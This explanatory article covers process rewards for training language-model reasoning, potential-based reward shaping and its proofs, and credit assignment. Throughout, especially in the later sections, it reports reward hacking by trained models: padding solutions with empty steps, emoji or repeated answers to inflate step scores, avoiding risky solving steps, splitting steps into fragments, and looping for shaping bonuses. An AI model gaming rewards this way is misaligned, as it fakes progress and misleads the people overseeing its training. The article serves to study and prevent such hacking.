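# Rewarding Progress in Multi-Step Reasoning: Potential-Based Shaping, Step Likelihoods and Reward Hacking

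## What does it mean to reward a reasoning step for progress?

Large language models work through problems in mathematics, programming and logic by writing out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score depends only on whether the final answer is right. A more detailed score also rates the individual steps. One way to rate a step is by its *progress*, meaning how much it changed the model's chance of reaching a right answer.

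Researchers began rewarding progress because a single verdict on a long solution gives little information about where it went well or badly. The idea is related to potential-based shaping, a 1999 theory about extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged. It is also vulnerable to reward hacking, an old problem in reinforcement learning where a model can learn to collect the reward without getting better at the task.

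### Reasoning as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of decisions. In each state, the learner takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this description to written reasoning. The state is the problem together with all the steps so far, often called a *prefix*, and the action is the next step. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible next step a probability, in this case the language model being trained.

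Each action adds a step to the end of the prefix, and the longer text is the next state. The only randomness is in the model's choice of step. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out the practical benefit that anyone can return to an earlier state by feeding the partial text back into the model, which most other environments for reinforcement learning do not allow. When models browse the web or run tools, however, the environment's reply can be random and the text may leave out part of the true state, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) observes.

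The boundaries between reasoning steps are a matter of convention. Setlur and colleagues split solutions at line breaks. Kazemnejad and colleagues did the same for grade-school problems, but for competition problems they also split at punctuation outside formulas, and they tried to divide any piece longer than 100 characters further, for instance at an equals sign. These choices matter because when every step receives a reward, the number of steps affects the total.

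### Rewards, values and a running example

An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end, and is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* goes to an individual reasoning step. It often comes from a *process reward model* (PRM), which is trained to score each step or prefix.

The *value* of a prefix is the expected total reward when the policy continues from it. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and a late reward counts as much as an early one, the value is the *success probability*, the chance that the policy reaches a correct final answer from that prefix.

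As an invented example, suppose a small model is asked to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, and that its success probability is 0.20 before it writes anything. In one solution, the first step correctly plans to add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtract the count of numbers included twice. This raises the success probability to 0.50. The second step restates that only numbers up to 100 count, and the probability stays at 0.50. The third step miscounts the multiples of 15 as five, and the probability drops to 0.30. The fourth step lists those multiples, corrects the count to six and sets up 33 + 20 − 6, which raises the probability to 0.90. The fifth step gives the correct answer, 47, so the final probability is 1.

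The changes are +0.30, 0, −0.20, +0.60 and +0.10. They sum to 0.80, which is the final 1 minus the initial 0.20, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. Mathematicians call this cancellation *telescoping*.

Each of these changes is also an *advantage* in the technical sense: the value of taking a particular step minus the average value of the prefix before it. Since a step fully determines the next prefix, the value of taking the step is just the success probability of the prefix it leads to. In symbols, with V for success probability, s for a prefix and a for a step,

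$$A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where for the last step the outcome itself takes the place of V(s<sub>t+1</sub>). The word "average" matters here. If the success probability is 0.20 at the start, then the prefixes one step later must also average 0.20, weighted by how often the model writes each of them. Should 40% of its first steps lead to prefixes worth 0.50, the other 60% must lead to prefixes worth nothing. So a policy's advantages at any prefix average to zero, and a positive one marks a step that beat the policy's own habits.

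### How a reward changes the model

Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most of this training, work on solutions that the model has just written. For each step in such a solution, the algorithm asks how much reward followed, and it raises or lowers the probability of that step in proportion:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

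J is the expected total reward, θ is the model's parameters, and π is the policy. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes step a<sub>t</sub> more likely after prefix s<sub>t</sub>. The bracket in front of it is a number, the weight. A positive weight makes the step more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. A step is a run of tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one), and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in practice every token gets the step's weight.

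Two quantities make up that weight. G<sub>t</sub> is the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end. It leaves out earlier rewards because a step cannot affect them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses the term in describing REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, for a language model whose only reward comes at the last token. The other quantity, b, is a *baseline*, a number that may depend on the prefix but not on the step chosen. Subtracting it does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible next steps must sum to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out on average. A good baseline reduces the noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that noise is worst when rewards are sparse, since the samples are then mostly zeros and ones.

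Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix and uses the prediction as a baseline. It also stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has moved a set distance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit but drops the second network. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

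### One reward for a whole solution

With only an outcome reward, the return-to-go is the same at every step, so all five steps of the example have a return-to-go of 1, including the miscount. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same weight, as *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. If the model writes five answers to the counting problem and one is right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every token of the correct answer gets a weight of +2 and every token of the other four gets −0.5. If a wrong answer opened with the same good plan as the correct one, the tokens of that plan also get −0.5.

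This is the *credit-assignment problem* of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. A better baseline does not fully solve it. If we subtract the exact success probability of each prefix from the final reward of 1, the weights for the five steps become 0.80, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.10. The miscount still gets +0.50 because this solution recovered from it. PPO computes its weights this way in the setting that Kazemnejad and colleagues found best for their runs, except that it uses a network's estimate instead of the true probability and rescales the results.

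Outcome rewards can still correct the miscount. Over enough samples, solutions with the miscount will fail more often than solutions without it, so the average update will make the miscount less likely. But this can take many samples, especially when answers are long. According to Zhang, answers run from about 500 tokens on grade-school problems to 30,000 or more on hard competition mathematics, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on one recent contest. Zhang calls treating all those tokens equally "a crude approximation" that still works for shorter answers.

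To measure how uneven the true credit is across steps, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the success probability before and after each step on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all, so a few steps decide the result. GRPO and similar methods ignore this unevenness yet do well in practice, which is a fair objection to the view that step-level credit is essential. Kazemnejad and colleagues answer that PPO's value networks, the usual alternative, barely beat chance at ranking possible next steps, so little was lost by removing them.

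### Correctness, promise and progress

The obvious remedy is to reward each step, but that doesn't settle what the reward should measure. Researchers have tried at least three different measures, all called process rewards.

**Correctness.** In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid but poor suggestion. They used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM) to predict whether a step is correct. On a set of held-out MATH problems, the solution the PRM picked from many samples had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than with a model trained only on final answers. They used the PRM only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the solver.

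The argument for rewarding correct steps is that bad reasoning can still reach a right answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model solves 2x + 4 = 10 by claiming that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and then subtracting 2 to get x = 3. The answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, and an outcome reward still gives it full credit. The objection is that a correct step may be useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that correctness labels do not necessarily track whether the model is on the right path. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) therefore scores validity and redundancy separately, and reserves its neutral label for steps that are correct but make no progress toward the solution.

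A reward can instead measure a step's **promise**, meaning how likely the solution so far is to end in a correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. A coarser version marks the step as good if any completion gets there. Neither version needs human labels beyond the final answers. Promise differs from logical correctness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a logically correct step need not have a higher chance of leading to a correct answer.

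Setlur and colleagues argue for rewarding progress, which is the change in promise that a step produces. They object to rewarding promise itself because it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of the prefix it started from. In their example, a search compares steps from two prefixes. One step lowers its success probability by 0.05 and the other raises its own by 0.20, but ranking by promise keeps the harmful step because it started from a better position. Their objection to rewarding correctness is more contentious. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds the answer, and that a reward should not penalize it for that. They measure progress under a second model, using trained scorers that they call process advantage verifiers.

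On the counting problem, the three rewards would have the following values, where the correctness reward is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Step | Correctness | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes the plan | 1 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 2. Restates the range | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3. Miscounts | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 4. Corrects the count | 1 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 5. Answers 47 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
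| Total | 4 | 3.20 | +0.80 |

Rewarding correctness gives step 2, which only restates what is known, as much as the decisive step 4. Rewarding promise gives the restatement as much as the plan, and still gives the miscount in step 3 a positive reward. Only rewarding progress gives the restatement zero and the miscount a negative reward. Step 4 receives +0.60, of which 0.20 recovers the loss from step 3. Including that 0.20 is fair only because step 3 was penalized for the loss.

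Progress and promise both depend on final answers, so neither distinguishes sound reasoning from a mistake that happens to lead to the right answer. For example, if a model often follows the mistaken step "x must be half of 10" with a lucky correction, writing that step raises the model's success probability and earns a positive reward.

### Why step rewards offer more openings

*Reward hacking*, or gaming, means earning more of the computed reward without doing better at the intended task. Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the difficulty of writing a reward that fits the task exactly, which leaves mismatches that training can exploit.

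A model can also exploit an outcome reward, by guessing or by writing code that does nothing except pass the known tests. But it gets that reward at most once per answer, and only at the end. It can get a step reward at every step, and it decides how many steps to write. Suppose the model learns to restate the range ten more times after making its plan. The correctness total rises from 4 to 14 and the promise total from 3.20 to 8.20, for the same answer. A solution that makes the plan, restates the range twenty times and then answers wrongly gets a promise total of 10.50, more than three times that of the honest solution. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models filled their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, or cut them to very few steps, with no gain in accuracy.

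A program can compare a final answer with a known one, but most reasoning steps have no such check, so a trained model has to judge them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that this learned judge, a process reward model (PRM), brings back the gameability that checkable answers had removed. Each scored step gives the judge another chance to err in favour of the model being trained, and training reinforces the errors that increase its reward.

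This probably explains part of a pattern that Liu and colleagues found across the literature. PRMs often beat outcome-based models at choosing among finished solutions, which don't change in response to the scores. In reinforcement learning, where the model adapts to the scores, the advantage is much less clear and the hacking can be severe. Setlur and colleagues put the earlier gains from automatically trained PRMs at only 1 to 2% over outcome models. Much of the appeal of rewarding progress is that, with exact success probabilities, ten restatements would earn no reward. In practice, these probabilities have to be estimated, and if the estimate rose slightly with every restatement, all ten would be rewarded.

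## When does a shaping reward leave the best policy unchanged?

A reward for progress is added to the reward for the task itself, and this can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall. In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set out to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

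Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so each round trip earns a net reward of 1. With no limit on round trips, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

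Later agents had the same problem. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015), an agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. It got worse with practice because it found a loop that earned the bonus. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing agent that received points for hitting green blocks along the track and went in circles instead of finishing the race.

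The fix is to subtract as much reward for a move back as the bonus adds for a move forward. Klassen assigns the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in value to the reward. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general requirement that, when late rewards count as much as early ones, the extra rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero.

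### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. It covers tasks with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which means that a reward t steps in the future counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its face value. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s, and pays an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

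$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Adding F to the task's own reward is called *potential-based shaping*. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly chosen one. The same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward.

The proof is the telescoping sum from the counting problem, with discounts. Take any sequence of states from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>N</sub>, with task rewards r<sub>t</sub> along the way, and add up everything the learner receives:

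$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because the learner gains γ<sup>t</sup>Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) when it arrives at s<sub>t</sub> and loses the same amount when it leaves, so only the first and last terms remain. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving a deduction of Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The learner is already in s<sub>0</sub> when it makes its first choice, so no choice can change that deduction.

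The same result is often written in terms of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best one in the shaped task therefore falls short by the same amount in the original task. This is reassuring because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

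Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues specify the missing knowledge as how actions lead from one state to another. A bonus of the wrong form is therefore unsafe in general, but it need not do damage in every task. When Harutyunyan and colleagues gave a similar direct bonus in a pole-balancing task, it hurt the agent's performance much less than on the grid.

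In written reasoning, a prefix only ever grows, so a model can never return to an earlier state and cannot loop as the bicycle did. But with a discount of 1, *every* step reward fits the formula, because we can define the potential of a prefix as the sum of the step rewards earned so far. A reward of 1 per correct step, for example, is the change in the number of correct steps. A model can still increase that reward by adding idle restatements. For a language model, then, writing the reward as a difference in potential gives no protection by itself, and the protection has to come from the potential at the end of the solution.

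### Where the guarantee stops

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the end term, γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>), for tasks that stop. In these tasks the term does not vanish, and it depends on where the learner ends up. In his example, a learner in a state of potential 0 can move to either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first state and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the learner prefers the first state, which gives no reward of its own, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

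Dropping the shaping reward on the final move doesn't solve this, because the same imbalance can occur one move earlier. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero at the state where a trajectory stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. The shaping reward on the final move then subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up.

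With a discount of 1, the final potential can be any constant, because every finished attempt receives the same addition. Klassen's bicycle example has a single goal with a potential of 9, which does no harm. With a discount below 1, a positive constant adds more the sooner the task ends, so it rewards finishing sooner. Setting the final potential equal to the outcome reward is also harmless when the discount is 1. A correct answer then receives 2 instead of 1, and Ng and colleagues include multiplication by a positive number among the changes that preserve the optimal policy. A progress reward has this effect when it ends on the true outcome and is added to a separate outcome reward.

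Time limits matter in practice because developers cap the length of a model's answers. Suppose the cap cuts off the counting solution after its fourth step, when the success probability is 0.90. If the trainer doesn't reset the potential to zero, the model keeps 0.90 − 0.20 = +0.70 in shaping rewards for an answer it never gave. The reset subtracts 0.90 at the last step, so the total is −0.20, the same as for every other failed attempt at this problem, however many restatements it contains.

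Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount in the shaping reward must also match the learner's. Otherwise the gain on arrival and the loss on departure no longer cancel. Suppose a model does not discount its rewards but the shaping reward uses γ = 0.9. Restating the range at a potential of 0.50 then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.05, and ten restatements give −0.50. This adds a preference for short solutions that the outcome reward did not contain, although a developer might like that result.

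The potential must also depend only on the state, not on the action taken there. Harutyunyan and colleagues show how an action-dependent potential can go wrong. An expert who wants to encourage one action in one state might give that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. Taking the action then earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the action the expert recommended. A known fix is for the learner to add the potential back whenever it compares actions.

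Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any reward into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method learns an action-dependent potential during training, built so that its changes reproduce the expert's reward on average. They argued that if these potentials start at zero, the learner needs no correction when it chooses an action. But the sum of shaping rewards telescopes from the moment of each choice, and by then the potentials have moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions. In 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* re-examined the method on a grid and on pole balancing. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that line of work showed in theory and in experiments that the method can change the optimal policy. The 2020 paper proposed leaving the reward alone and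 using the expert's advice only to influence which actions the learner tries, with that influence fading to zero.

### Potentials that change during training

A model's success probability from a given prefix changes as the model learns, so a potential built from it changes too. Ng and colleagues had assumed a fixed potential, and some researchers believed that the potential had to settle before the learner could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. The guarantee survives if each state enters the sum with the potential it had at the time of the visit:

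$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

Here t is the time when the learner arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The learner still loses on leaving a state the amount it gained on arriving, so the sum telescopes as before and leaves a deduction of Φ(s<sub>0</sub>,t<sub>0</sub>). Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with random potentials that never converged. Grześ adds that his condition on final states also applies to changing potentials.

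When training a language model, the trainer may update the scorer between solutions, but within one solution it should score each prefix once, add that score when the model reaches the prefix, and subtract the same score when the model moves on. If it makes a new estimate for the subtraction, it might add 0.55 for a prefix and subtract only 0.50, leaving an extra 0.05 in the total reward. Such errors cancel on average if they are independent and unbiased, but not if the model can influence them.

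Potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy, but it can affect learning. For methods that keep a table of estimated Q-values, Wiewiora (2011) shows that it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both make identical changes to their tables. The proof is by induction: at each update, the potential terms in the shaping reward match those in the second learner's initial estimates. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any learner that chooses actions by comparing Q-values behaves identically in both cases.

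A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. Devlin and Kudenko show that a changing potential is more than an initial guess, because a guess made at the start cannot account for later changes in the potential. A changing potential can keep guiding exploration throughout training.

A good estimate of each state's value under the best policy makes a helpful potential. Klassen observes that if the potential equals that value exactly, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. Someone who knew the exact values would have little need to train, so designers approximate them. For a robot whose moves on a grid succeed about 80% of the time, one estimate is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

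A bad guess can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites results that a learner with initial values set too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. A recent robotics experiment also shows that leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't guarantee that learning goes well. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on an easier reward, then switched to one closer to the real task. Mean final success was 0.163 with an abrupt switch and 0.036 when they added potential-based shaping after the switch, using the old value network as the potential. Each figure averages only eight runs, which varied a good deal, but the drop fits their warning that an old value network can feed stale estimates into training.

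### For a language model, the potential is a baseline

Policy-gradient training has no table of Q-values to initialise, so the potential has to show up somewhere else. To find it, set the discount to 1 and the final potential to 0, and let R be the outcome reward for a solution of T steps. The return-to-go at step t, with shaping, is

$$G'_t=R+\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=R-\Phi(s_t).$$

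Without shaping, it would be R. Shaping only subtracts a number that depends on the current prefix and not on the step chosen next, which is the definition of a baseline. Exact shaping therefore changes only the noise in the updates, not their average direction. This is stronger than the original theorem, which concerns only the optimal policy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) notes the underlying fact that shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged, for any policy.

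In the counting problem, with the success probability as the potential, the rewards work out as follows.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Outcome reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes the plan | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2. Restates the range | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3. Miscounts | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4. Corrects the count | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
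| 5. Answers 47 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

The two rewards for the last step sum to +0.10, so the reward at each step equals the progress reward from before. But the returns-to-go equal the weights from the earlier calculation, which subtracted the success probability from a plain outcome reward, so the miscount still gets +0.50. Summing perfect progress rewards to the end of the solution therefore gives the outcome reward minus a good baseline.

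A smaller calculation confirms that the average update is unchanged. Suppose again that the model opens with the good plan 40% of the time, after which it succeeds half the time, and that its other openings always fail. Suppose also that a single parameter controls the log-odds of the plan. A small increase in this parameter raises the log-probability of the plan at a rate of 0.6 and lowers that of the other openings at a rate of 0.4. With the bare outcome as the weight, the average push on the parameter is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. With a potential of 0.20 at the start, the average weight is +0.30 for the plan and −0.20 for the rest, so the average push is still 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.12. The variance falls by a third, from 0.058 to 0.038. If the potential at the start were 1, which is far too high, the average push would still be 0.12, but the variance would rise to 0.154.

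The potential subtracted must be the one *before* the step. If a bug subtracts the success probability after the step instead, the plan gets a weight of +0.50 in the half of cases where the solution succeeds and −0.50 in the other half, which averages to zero. The same happens at every step, good or bad, so the expected update is zero and the model learns nothing. This is the most extreme violation of the rule against action-dependent potentials, because in written reasoning the step determines the next prefix and therefore the potential after it.

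Common training methods can remove even the effect on noise. In PPO, if shaping lowers every return by Φ(s), an accurate value network will lower its predictions by Φ(s) too, so the difference between return and prediction doesn't change. In GRPO, an answer's total shaped reward is R − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the problem. Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

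These results hold for the plain policy gradient with unlimited samples. Real training uses finite batches and limits the size of each update, so noise affects the final policy. A baseline that reduces this noise can help a lot, even though it doesn't change which steps should be reinforced.

### The price of the guarantee

Exact shaping is safe because it does not change the model's incentives. A developer who wants step rewards to train behavior that the outcome reward would not must therefore depart from the exact form.

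One way is to stop adding up future rewards. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* introduced an adjustable version of this, which PPO later adopted. The method applies potential-based shaping with an estimated value function as the potential, then discounts later shaped rewards by an additional factor λ. At λ = 1 the sum of shaped rewards telescopes, and the weight is the outcome minus the baseline. At λ = 0 only the step's own progress counts. The miscount in the counting problem gets a weight of +0.50 at λ = 1, about +0.13 at λ = 0.5, and −0.20 at λ = 0, where the miscounting step is penalized.

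Rewarding each step only for its own progress also leaves the average update unchanged, provided the potential is the model's exact success probability. In the two-opening calculation, rewarding the first step this way still gives an average update of 0.12, but the variance drops to 0.002, a twenty-fourth of its value when only the outcome is rewarded, so far fewer samples are needed to estimate the update.

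The direction changes when the potential is something other than the model's own success probability. Suppose the scorer rates the hopeless openings at 0.60 instead of 0. Their progress is then +0.40, more than the plan's +0.30, and the average push becomes −0.024, so training makes the good plan less likely. With full telescoping, the same mistake would not have harmed the first step, because a later step would have subtracted the 0.60. A different potential can also help. If it rates a good plan more highly than the model's current skill warrants, it would push the model towards that plan before the model can carry it out reliably.

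Some developers break the form on purpose. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, start from potential-based shaping for language models and then argue that strictly preserving the original policy is a mistake, because the outcome reward ignores the cost of long answers. They weight each segment of a solution by

$$A_k=R+\alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big),$$

where Φ is an estimated success rate, α is 0.3, and γ<sub>k</sub> falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. This departs from exact shaping in two ways. Each segment receives only its own change in potential, without the later changes that would cancel it, and the varying discount acts as a tax on length, heaviest where the potential is already high. In their tests on three models, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average over GRPO, with roughly 30% fewer tokens. In place of the original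 guarantee they prove a weaker one, that correct solutions always earn more in total than incorrect ones.

That weaker guarantee still allows the reward to change which correct solution the model prefers, which is what Ai and colleagues want. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) instead correct the scores of process reward models so that they leave the optimal policy unchanged and can affect only how the model reaches it.

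## Why reward the change in a step score and not the score itself?

The simplest way to train with a process reward model (PRM) is to add its score for every step to the reward for a correct answer. In early experiments on small models, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*) found that a model trained this way learned to write long strings of empty steps and ended up worse at mathematics than before training.

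They used PPO to train the open model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on MATH. To get labels for the PRM, they had a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, write 16 solutions to each training question, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The larger model then wrote eight continuations from each step of these solutions. They counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the known answer.

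This standard is easy to meet. If the larger model succeeds from a prefix only 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds. At a 50% success rate, the chance is above 99%. A PRM that has learned these labels well will therefore score most prefixes close to 1.

Let c<sub>k</sub> be the PRM's score after step k, a number between 0 and 1, and let R be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a solution of K steps, the model earned

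$$5R+\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k,$$

less a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems with greedy decoding, in which it always writes the most likely next token. Training on the success reward R alone raised this to 30.58%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, and the damage continued in later passes.

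An outcome model predicts whether the finished solution is correct. Adding its score made no difference (30.57%), presumably because a prediction of correctness adds nothing when the trainer can check the answer directly.

### What the model wrote

Gao and colleagues print one of the degenerate solutions, to a question that asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". They contain no pattern, numbers or formula, but the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps are just a single word or an emoji. The return for this solution was 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

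Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM could not recognise meaningless repetition as poor. Their example supports this only in part. The PRM badly overrated the empty headings at the start, but it gave low scores to the emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). Because scores run from 0 to 1, even a low-scoring step adds to the total, so the model always gains by writing another one. A better PRM would reduce the gain from each useless step, but the incentive to pad would disappear only if every such step scored exactly zero.

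Six steps at 0.90 earn more than a correct answer. When solutions earn well over 100 for their length, the 5 for correctness accounts for little of the difference in their rewards. Training then mostly reinforces whatever produces more steps, although the model could in principle have both solved the problem and padded the solution.

Training on summed step scores can collapse even when incorrect steps get negative scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that scored steps this way on human labels, then used it to train the newer Qwen2.5-Math models. Training collapsed at update 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer. By update 80, the average over five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. This time the model wrote steps about how to think through the problem, which scored well, and avoided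 steps that solved it, where it could lose points. Cheng and colleagues blame the sum, whose range grows with the number of steps, and instead give each solution the value of its worst step.

The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a text and rewarded each sentence of reasoning that was faithful to it. The models produced sentences that were correct but added no information. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received step rewards for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After the thirtieth update, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result.

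### Why penalising or averaging length is not enough

If length is the problem, a developer might correct for it. A length penalty subtracts a constant for each step. Length normalisation divides every score by the number of steps, so the total is the average score.

To test both, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand. In one example, a boy has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half and shares the rest equally among five brothers. The correct solution ends with the answer 110. They padded it in three ways: with nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the sentence that states the answer. They then compared the return of each padded solution with that of the original, because a sound reward should never give the padded one a higher return.

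Raw PRM scores and scores with a length penalty both strongly favoured the nonsense steps and the copied middle steps. With enough copies of the answer sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the unpadded one under both the length penalty and length normalisation.

A per-step penalty fails because repeated steps can still score more than the penalty. If the penalty is 0.2, a repetition that scores 0.9 still adds 0.7 to the total. A penalty large enough to stop this would also make the net reward negative for most legitimate steps. Averaging fails because any step that scores above the current average raises it. In the earlier counting problem, the success probabilities after the five steps were 0.50, 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00. If the PRM gave these as its scores, they would average 0.64. Stating the answer ten more times, at a score of 1.00 each, would raise the average to 0.88.

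Later training runs confirmed this. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a reward that gave 60% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of its steps that a PRM marked as correct. The model began to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Splitting the correct parts raises the share even though the mistake remains. One mistake in five steps gives a share of 0.80, while one in twenty gives 0.95. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four designs they compared.

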